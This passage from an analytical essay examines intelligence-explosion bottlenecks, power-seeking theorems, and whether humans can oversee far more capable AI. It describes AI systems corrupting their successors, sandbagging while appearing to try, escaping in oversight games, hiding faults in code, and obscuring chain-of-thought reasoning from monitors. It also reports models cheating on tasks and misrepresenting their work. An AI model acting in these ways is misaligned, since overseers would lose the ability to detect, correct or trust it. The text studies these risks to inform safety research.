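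Under that assumption, researchers can partly make up for missing chips by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far they can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results: labour can replace computing power fairly easily if small experiments are good enough, but hardly at all if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in the second case, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, and the company would then train a larger model.

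Some evidence supports each version. Researchers can already predict the performance of large models from very small ones. But the Transformer improves performance much more when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they use little, so a small test would have understated its value. Chan and colleagues fairly call the evidence mixed. An AI workforce might get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

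A bottleneck of this kind could still allow a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on GreaterWrong, considers a formula in which labour is a weak substitute for computing power, and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If that increase came all at once and the number of chips then stayed fixed, progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. With β at about 1, the growth rate would halve each time software quality doubled. In roughly the first six months, the company would still make as much progress as it would in about 22 months at today's pace. After that, progress would be slower than it is now.

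This example shows how a loop could fade and still be dangerous. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but this seems too strong, because a single large increase in research labour could compress almost two years of progress into six months. Ho and Whitfill note that r mainly affects what happens in the long run, whereas people trying to keep an AI system under control may care more about the first six months.

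Tasks that AI cannot do, or cannot do well, might have a similar effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end when the part of the work AI has improved no longer matters much. Thorstad's example of a process that engineers can speed up only in part has the same limit, and progress stalls there unless AI starts improving the rest as well. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks if the automation spreads fast enough, but they say nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

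Data could also be a limit. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may not be able to write useful demonstrations for systems that are more capable than they are. Models can practise mathematics and programming on problems whose answers a computer can check, but a system learning biology might have to wait for the results of laboratory experiments.

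### Generation time

Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The standard equation leaves out this wait because it treats improvement as continuous. Ord instead models improvement as a series of steps that each take time. He calls the length of a step the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

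He illustrates its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the AI systems think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The infinite series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... sums to 4, so computing speed would have a vertical asymptote at four years, passing every finite level before then.

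If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes three. After four years there have been five doublings, so computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then grows sixteenfold each year, which is still extraordinary, but it never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that growth in steps reaches a vertical asymptote only if capability grows without limit as the steps continue and the generation times add up to a finite total. The times can fall towards zero without their total being finite. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each step improves the system enormously. If the times shrink quickly enough, as in Solomonoff's series, even a small fixed gain at each step produces an asymptote.

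Real generation times vary widely. According to Ord, an AI can take only seconds to rewrite the programs that give a model its tools and instructions, but a new way of training a model from scratch takes months, and a replacement for today's chip-making machines could take decades. He expects the quick improvements to run out soon if nothing else changes. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important slow process, since they can take three months or more. A company could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training.

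On this basis Ord thinks an explosion might have several phases. As AI took over the research, generation times would fall and growth would accelerate. Once generation times could fall no further, capability would grow at a steady but very high rate, then level off near some limit. That limit might come from chip design, the type of algorithm or the available data, and it might be far below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

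AI progress could be dangerous even without an asymptote. Ord observes that if AI made everything happen ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Suppose safety researchers need three months to review a new system. If progress were ten times faster than today, capability would advance during the review as much as it now does in 30 months. To limit that advance to what now happens in a three-month review, they would have to finish in nine days. Software efficiency currently improves by about 60% in three months, and at ten times the pace it would improve about a hundredfold in the same period.

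Generation time affects what the reviewers could do about this. If each new model took three months to train, they could finish examining one before the next was ready, but the next would contain 30 months of progress. If the company updated its model every week, the version they had examined would be thirteen updates old by the time they reported. The company could wait for each review, but that would slow it down. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least let outsiders see how long a review could take before it became useless.

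### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any increase in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in a finite time, a much stricter definition than Chan's.)

Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their figures, making training algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They also assume that, over time, a 1% increase in research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 points increases research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full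 point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, and that AI increases total research output by less than it speeds up the tasks people use it for.

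This is only slightly reassuring, because the 9% is an average over more than a year and the effect of each point has probably been growing. As an invented example, if productivity had risen only 1.4-fold over the first nine points and then reached fourfold in total over the last seven, the recent figure would be 15%. The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms are becoming ten times more efficient each year instead of three, as one estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues has it, and their other figures hold, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimate of current feedback. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year rather than threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

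In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper describe the calibration as "very loose". They don't find any of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

The companies' own figures are rising quickly, but they measure different things. The share of Anthropic's research done with only high-level supervision, which reached 26% in August, measures how much people take part. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of approved code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code needn't mean better models. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown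 a hundredfold in six months. This measures the resources OpenAI put in, and the final share could still be small, since the company didn't publish the starting one.

Measures of research judgement are more informative. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the company's 2025 models. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. AI might write nearly all of a company's code well before it could do nearly all of the company's research, and the 17-month calculation begins only when AI does all the research.

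### More researchers or better ones

The usual models of an intelligence explosion describe an increase in research labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

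Chan and colleagues extend the model to more capable systems by assuming that a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable. Perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, in which case greater capability would speed up research more than the model predicts. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, so the returns to research could be lower if measured in intelligence.

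We can use Cunningham and colleagues' figures to make a rough guess at how far an explosion could raise capability. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about four and a half points to the capabilities index. Reaching a tenfold pace in the 17-month calculation takes about nine doublings, so it would add about 40 points, or two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But we cannot infer from an index of test scores how much better a system 40 points ahead would be at deceiving its overseers or planning a takeover. The relation between computing power and scores also might not hold over so large a gain.

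Other measures have the same difficulty. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Ord points out that the time horizon could become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in the tests, even if it learned slowly or lacked creativity.

The gap might also vary widely between tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. That could be enough to keep the feedback loop going, because much of AI research consists of such tasks. Persuasion and political strategy might lag far behind, because nobody can quickly score millions of attempts at them. Hacking is easier to practise, because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. An explosion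 might therefore produce a system that was superhuman at escaping from its computers well before it was superhuman at getting people to obey it.

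## Whether more capable systems seek power more, and whether their successors would

An intelligence explosion could make AI systems far more capable without changing what they try to do. In the invented figures given earlier, the chance that a system seeks power stayed at 10% however capable it was. That assumption could be wrong because more capable systems might be more inclined to seek power, or because systems designed by AI might have worse goals than systems designed by people.

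### The power-seeking theorems

Claims about what highly capable AI would want often rest on intuition. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove such a claim. They model a system that moves between states of the world by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. They ask what optimal policies tend to do when we don't know the reward function.

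In a simplified version of their example, a system can switch itself off permanently, or stay on and then settle in one of three other states, A, B or C. The system cares only about where it ends up. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be assigned in 24 possible orders.

| First move | Final states it can lead to | Orders that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Off | 6 of 24 |
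| Stay on | A, B or C | 18 of 24 |

Staying on is better in three-quarters of the cases, even though nothing about A, B or C makes them attractive. This is because all three require staying on, and the best of the four states is more likely to be one of them than the fourth.

The general proof starts with any reward function for which switching off is best and exchanges the rewards of Off and A, which makes staying on best. Each reward function that favours switching off therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so those that favour switching off can never be the majority. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for environments in which one branch contains a copy of the options on another. They compare the result to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function.

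"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward that an optimal policy could collect starting from it, taken over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. A free choice between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, a choice of three has 3/4, and a choice of a hundred has about 0.99. Options beyond that add almost nothing, so a system could prefer the branch with more options but be willing to give up little for it.

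The theorems also apply to larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, dying rules out thousands of outcomes that a living player could still reach. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, a system that can see which state it is in, and an exactly optimal policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the system gives later rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones. In the original example, a system that optimized only for its next state would be no more likely to choose the branch with more options. Turner and colleagues accept that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that developers usually try to choose a good reward function, which makes some rearrangements much more likely than others. They also describe an environment in which gaining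 power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the policy be optimal. Its results cover many decision-makers that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal. It is still uncertain whether trained AI systems fit this description. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Developers use reward to adjust a system's behaviour, and a system that learned to be helpful in this way might not seek the reward itself.

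### Why the theorems are weak predictions

A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses a similar example to distinguish the claim that power would be useful to a system that had it from the claim that it would be rational for the system to pursue it. Whether the pursuit is rational also depends on what the system would have to give up, how likely it is to fail, and what else it could do. A system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

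Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. If there are only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. In more complicated decisions, he finds that the agent would be somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that lead to further choices. The last bias resembles Turner's result. For example, if there is a different prize each day and taking one ends the game, the agent will probably wait on the first day, because one of the later prizes is probably better.

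A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose the agent can choose certain safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Roulette can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires would tend to prefer it. Gallow adds that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

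Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results assume desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Real systems get their desires from training. Arguments that count the rearrangements of a reward function have much the same weakness, so neither approach can settle what real systems would want.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that many intelligent systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, a system might prefer to stay switched on but be unwilling to take over the world to do so.

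He also shows that the theorem's prediction is easy to reverse. Suppose developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the system does harmless things such as counting sheep. Once there, it can never leave. If Dreamland had nine states in the small example above, it would contain the best state in nine cases out of twelve, so most reward functions would favour going there. If the theorem predicted real behaviour, developers could therefore make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. But a sophisticated system might realise that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and in that case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

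The second answer is surely right, but it weakens the theorem more than the general idea. A system that wanted to prove mathematical theorems would ignore Dreamland because nothing there would help, and it might resist shutdown for the same reason. This prediction follows from the system's particular goal and doesn't require counting reward functions.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging a system's values tells us much about how it could easily have turned out. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swap the values he gives these outcomes, we get a person who prefers robbery, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements favour some crime. It doesn't follow that he could easily have been a criminal. Training might likewise make good values much more common than a count of the possibilities suggests. This is true, but whether it does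 so depends on how well training works, and people who expect misalignment doubt that it works well enough.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goal. He finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A simple case suggests why. If one option lets an agent bring about A or B, and another lets it bring about C or D, neither is better for every goal. An option that lets it bring about any of the four, with no added drawbacks, is at least as good as either of them for any goal. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a better guide to superhuman systems than to present ones.

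### Wanting power more, or finding it easier to get

Greater ability might strengthen a system's tendency to seek power, or it might only help the system act on a tendency it already has. Turner's theorems provide little evidence about the first possibility because they compare different choices by an optimal system, not systems with different levels of ability.

Greater capability could increase or reduce a system's power-seeking. A more capable system can plan further ahead, which can give it a reason to keep its options open. But it may also better understand what its developers want. Many arguments depend on a system being wise enough to overthrow humanity but too simple to appreciate the reasons not to. Thorstad called this the "wise fool problem" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts that a system could understand those reasons without acting on them, but thinks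 people who expect this should argue for it.

The second effect doesn't require the system's goals to change. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until an attack would probably succeed, then attacks. Similarly, in Carlsmith's example, people who wouldn't found a company would still pick up a cheque.

Gallow objects that such arguments assume something about a superintelligence's desires when they say that seeking power would have lower costs for it, since a cost is something one doesn't want. He is right that we can't infer low costs from intelligence alone. But in a treacherous turn, the desires stay the same and only the chance of success changes. The system in the earlier example valued a successful takeover at 100 and continuing to work under human control at 20. If it also disliked harming people so much that it valued a takeover at less than 20, it wouldn't attempt one even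 if it were certain to succeed. So greater ability would make power-seeking more common only among systems whose objections to it were fairly weak. Developers who could make those objections strong would have much less to fear from superhuman ability.

### What tests of misbehaviour can show

Even a clear rise in misbehaviour from one model to the next could come from either effect. In an invented example, testers give two models the same task in a simulated computer network. The older model completes an attack that nobody requested in 6% of runs, and the newer, more capable model does so in 30%.

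The newer model could complete more attacks because it attempts them more often or because it succeeds more often. Perhaps both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and the older one succeeded in a fifth of its attempts while the newer one always succeeded. Neither would then be more inclined to attack than the other. Or both might succeed whenever they tried, and the newer one might try five times as often. Telling these cases apart requires counting failed attempts too. The newer model would be more dangerous to people outside the test in either case, but better training could reduce the number of attempts, while better defences could reduce the number that succeed.

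Some evidence suggests that more capable systems behave better. Thorstad notes that the standard examples of misaligned goals come from very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and caused deforestation elsewhere. Any current language model can explain why the first agent's behavior was a mistake.

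Thorstad also tested a scenario from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with this aim. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave moral reasons.

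This is good evidence that language models understand instructions less literally than older systems did, but much weaker evidence about what they would do as agents. A model might say, when asked, that an attack would be wrong, yet still carry one out during a long task if that were the easiest way to finish. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, even though they presumably know that developers disapprove.

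The pattern of misbehaviour matters as well as the rate. If a model goes beyond its assigned task in 30 runs out of 100 but does something different each time, its actions are unlikely to form a plan. If its actions in all 30 runs serve the same goal, many copies of the model could work towards that goal without having to agree on it first. Greater capability could make misbehaviour more or less systematic. A better model makes fewer random mistakes, so the remaining ones would be more systematic, but people also give it longer tasks, over which its behaviour can vary more.

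None of this evidence measures a drive for lasting power. A model that attacks an outside company during a test may do so only because the attack helps with its task, and may have no use for the access afterwards. A better test would offer the model money or computers that were useless for the task. The testers could then see whether it took them, tried to keep them afterwards, and would accept a lower score to get them. They would also need to find the same behaviour in many unrelated tasks. A negative result would still be hard to interpret, because a model might recognise the test or have no realistic chance of keeping what it took.

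### When AI systems build their successors

People trained the systems compared so far. In an intelligence explosion, AI would increasingly choose the training data, design the tasks and decide which behaviour deserves a high score. Its mistakes about what people want could then affect the next system's goals. If the tree-cutting agent had set the scores for its successor, it might have rewarded fast cutting, and the successor would have learned the same mistake from scores that looked correct.

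Goals could drift in this way without any system intending it. Drift has no particular direction, so some would be harmless and some might be an improvement. But people would have less chance to notice harmful changes if they no longer designed the training themselves.

A misaligned system could also corrupt its successors on purpose. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI do this to every AI system that came after it, and Chan and colleagues have the same concern about systems "poisoning" their successors. The original system wouldn't need to gain any power itself. It might stay within its permissions until people switched it off, and leave a much more capable successor to pursue its goal.

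Deliberate corruption is worse than drift mainly because it is harder to reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation has a 5% chance of being misaligned if the previous one was aligned. If the misalignment is accidental and developers remove it half the time in the next generation, the twentieth generation has about a 9% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems protect their goals so well that developers remove the misalignment only 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 44%, even though new misalignment appears at the same rate.

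This danger comes more from a system's origin than from the speed of development. The calculation depends on the number of generations, not how long they take, and twenty generations could take twenty months or forty years. Speed makes the danger worse if developers have less time to examine each generation, so they remove fewer problems. Great capability also makes it worse if more capable systems are better at hiding what they have done.

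Ord's worst case also requires all later AI to descend from the corrupted system, or at least depend on it. If several companies built their systems separately, an uncorrupted system from one might detect the problem in another's. This protection would be weaker if one company were far ahead, because its rivals' systems might not be capable enough to analyze the leader's.

### Whether a misaligned system would hold back

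A misaligned system that wanted to shape its successor would have to align that successor with its own goals. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib argues that an AI system may be unable to control the goals of an improved successor and may therefore see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. If he is right, the systems most likely to seek power might also be reluctant to start an intelligence explosion.

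Two of Gallow's biases support this conclusion. An agent with random desires tends to prefer predictable results, and Gallow notes that an agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what it will choose afterwards. An agent with random desires also tends to keep them. Suppose it can either choose freely between two prizes or change its desires beforehand so that it will take the first prize. It might care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes. It can get either prize with its desires unchanged, or the first prize with its desires changed. If all three are equally likely to be the best, it does better to keep its desires two-thirds of the time.

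*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a system could be perfectly rational and not mind a successor with different goals. But Häggström's paperclip-maker judges any change of goal by how many paperclips will result. A system like that would have a reason to worry about its successor, even if rationality didn't require every system to do so.

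How strongly this reason would restrain a system depends on how much the system expects to achieve without a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 10% of what it wants if it builds no successor, 80% if it builds one that shares its goals, and nothing if it builds one that doesn't. Building is the better choice if the chance that the successor shares its goals is above 12.5%. If the system expects to achieve 70% by itself, that chance must be above 87.5%. Salib's argument therefore applies best to systems that are already doing well. A weak system that expects its developers to replace it next month would risk little by building a successor.

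The restraint would also weaken if alignment became easy for AI. A system that understood training well enough could pass its goals on to a successor with little risk. The same knowledge could help people align AI with their own goals, but a misaligned system might withhold it. The danger would be greatest if AI systems solved alignment before people did and people couldn't check whether the systems had solved it.

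A successor might share the system's goals without any special effort. Developers often improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and a small change may leave most of its goals as they were. The system could also improve itself in small steps and stop if something seemed wrong, though earlier steps might have altered the judgement it was relying on. Whether a successor would serve the system's goal also depends on what kind of goal it is. If the goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, any successor that makes paperclips will serve it, but if the goal is to get high scores for itself, even an exact copy may be a rival, because the copy would seek the scores for itself too.

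In practice, people would probably order most of the improvement of AI systems. A misaligned system that refused to help would reveal that it had goals of its own, and the company could give the work to another system. If the first system feared what its successor might want, it could do the work badly while seeming to try, or try to give the successor its own goals. So the same fear that would keep a system from choosing to build a successor could lead it to corrupt one it was ordered to build.

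It might also lead the system to be honest. A misaligned system that couldn't control its successors would share people's interest in delaying them, and could truthfully tell its developers that nobody yet knew how to give the next system the right goals. It would gain from this only if they slowed down rather than examining and retraining it.

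## Whether humans could monitor a system far more capable than they are

The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and whoever oversees it, and an intelligence explosion could make it very large. If people order a misaligned system to build its successor, it might do the work badly or pass its own goals on to the successor. People could prevent this only if they noticed it, and the system might be much better at hiding what it had done than they were at checking.

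Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers need both the understanding to recognise when they should act and the power to act. Without that understanding, a company that could switch a system off at any moment might never do so, because nothing looked wrong.

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how overseers can audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. At each stage, somebody has to judge the work of a system that may understand that work better than they do.

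### When checking is easier than doing

People often check work they couldn't have done themselves. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm the answer. A formal proof is an extreme case. Each line has to follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof however clever its author was. If a superhuman system proved a theorem that no human mathematician had managed to prove, people could accept the proof without trusting the system. They would still have to make sure that the theorem meant what they thought. For example, a program that has been proved never to send data over a network might still save the data where another program will send it.

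A long plan with delayed effects is much harder to check. Suppose a system proposes a fifteen-year reform of a country's power grid. Reviewers can check the budget and the engineering calculations, but the plan might also make the grid impossible to run without that system, and this might not become clear until the tenth year, after the old equipment is gone. Reviewers have no rule they can apply to each line, because the plan's value depends on how the world responds to it. If they choose plans by how good they look, they reward the system for making plans look good.

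Most AI research lies somewhere between these cases. Tests can show that a program works on the inputs people tried, but it may behave differently on others. It also matters whether a fault is accidental. If reviewers always read the most important tenth of the code, they may catch many of an honest programmer's worst mistakes, but a system trying to hide a fault would put it in the other nine-tenths. If they read a random tenth instead, they would miss a single hidden fault nine times out of ten, even if they recognised any fault they saw.

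### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. Scalable oversight means methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise stronger AI systems. Engels and colleagues treat it as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the other player's is H, the overseer wins with probability

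p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, which may differ from general ability. Engels and colleagues expect the relation between the two to have three phases. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless at the game and small improvements make no difference. Skill then rises linearly with general ability, and finally levels off once the player has learned everything that helps. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 16 can always win, and once a model has worked out the full strategy, greater intelligence doesn't help it. The language models they tested roughly followed the predicted curve.

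They then had models play four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two AI debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from an imaginary company while a second tries to stop it, and a third decides what happens. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

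| Game | Who gained more skill from general ability | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge; the debaters gained almost nothing | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The villagers, though both sides gained | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The model hiding the fault, though both gained | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer; the escaping AI gained almost nothing | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability increased, while debaters didn't become harder to judge, partly because each debater faces an equally capable opponent. But the result assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

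The low figures have more than one cause. In Wargames, general ability hardly helped the escaping AI, so the game seems to have favoured that side from the start. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because their altered programs were more likely to work. Among working faults, those from more capable models were no harder to spot. Even the strongest of these models did little better than 50% against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% estimate must depend heavily on extending the trend.

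All four estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line and already allow for intermediate overseers where they help. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave badly instead of training them to, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users' votes for the better of two answers and may partly reflect a pleasant style. The overseers were also AI models, not people. The games are therefore less useful for estimating anyone's chance against a superhuman system than for showing that some kinds of oversight withstand a capability gap much better than others.

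### AI systems as overseers of stronger ones

The handovers discussed earlier, in which each AI system helps make a slightly stronger one safe, resemble what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. In their model, each successfully overseen system becomes the next overseer, and the overseer has to win at every step.

Suppose each side's skill at the oversight task rises point for point with its general ability. If the overseer has an advantage of a points over an equally capable opponent, and a gap in general ability of g points is split into n equal steps, the overseer's lead in each step's contest is a − g/n. Adding steps makes each contest easier, but there are more contests to win. The table uses g = 400.

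| Task's advantage to the overseer | Steps | Lead in each contest | Chance of winning each | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 400 | 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 0 | 1 | −400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 2 | −200 | 24.0% | 5.8% |

When the task favours the overseer by 400 points, an overseer monitoring the system directly has an even chance of winning. Adding an intermediate overseer improves those odds, but using three is worse than using one. When the task gives the overseer no advantage, adding an intermediate overseer makes things worse, because oversight then depends on winning two contests, with the overseer as the weaker side in each.

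Intermediate overseers matter more when the gap is larger. With the same 400-point advantage and an 800-point gap, oversight succeeds about 9% of the time in one step and about 33% of the time in four, the highest rate for any number of steps. That is still well below the 57.7% possible with the smaller gap.

Adding more AI overseers is therefore not enough to make oversight safe, because they can only build on an advantage that the task already gives overseers. Developers who want to use AI to oversee AI would do better to look for tasks like checking proofs, or to redesign other tasks so that the stronger system has to show more of its work.

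The model could be too pessimistic because, like the earlier calculation about handovers, it leaves out the chance to go back a step after a failure. It could also be too optimistic because it assumes the contests are independent, but a misaligned system that got through one might deliberately let its successor through the next.

A weak overseer can help train a stronger system instead of checking its work. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the 30-point difference. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 then did language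 tasks at close to the level of GPT-3.5.

A student can outperform its teacher in this way because it already knows a great deal, and the teacher's scattered mistakes don't fit any simple pattern. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If human teachers consistently mistake persuasive arguments for sound ones, the student may learn to be persuasive. A misaligned student could also learn to give the right answers without changing its goals.

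Later researchers applied the method to models that process images and analysed mathematically when it should work, and automated researchers improved it in 2026. But nobody has yet been able to test it with human teachers and a generally superhuman system.

### What developers can see now

Developers already use AI to monitor AI, and much of what these monitors read is chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described this text as a new but fragile opportunity to check models for an intention to misbehave. They warned that monitors would still miss some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make the text less useful.

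The reasoning that models write out is an incomplete record of how they reach their answers. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

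In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was reassuring because a model that can't change its written reasoning on request probably can't disguise it from a monitor either.

Six months later this had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When the testers told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly.

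OpenAI also compared monitors that read only the chain of thought, only actions and outputs, or everything. Astra was generally harder than Sol to monitor from its chain of thought or from everything together, mainly because it wrote less and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Astra was easier to monitor from its actions and outputs alone, though the reason was not always reassuring. In one test both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because it hid the figures more clumsily.

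Reading a system's actions may be enough to catch it deleting a database, but is less useful for catching it deliberately doing poor safety research, because an honest failure would look the same. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests when told to, without alerting even monitors built to detect this.

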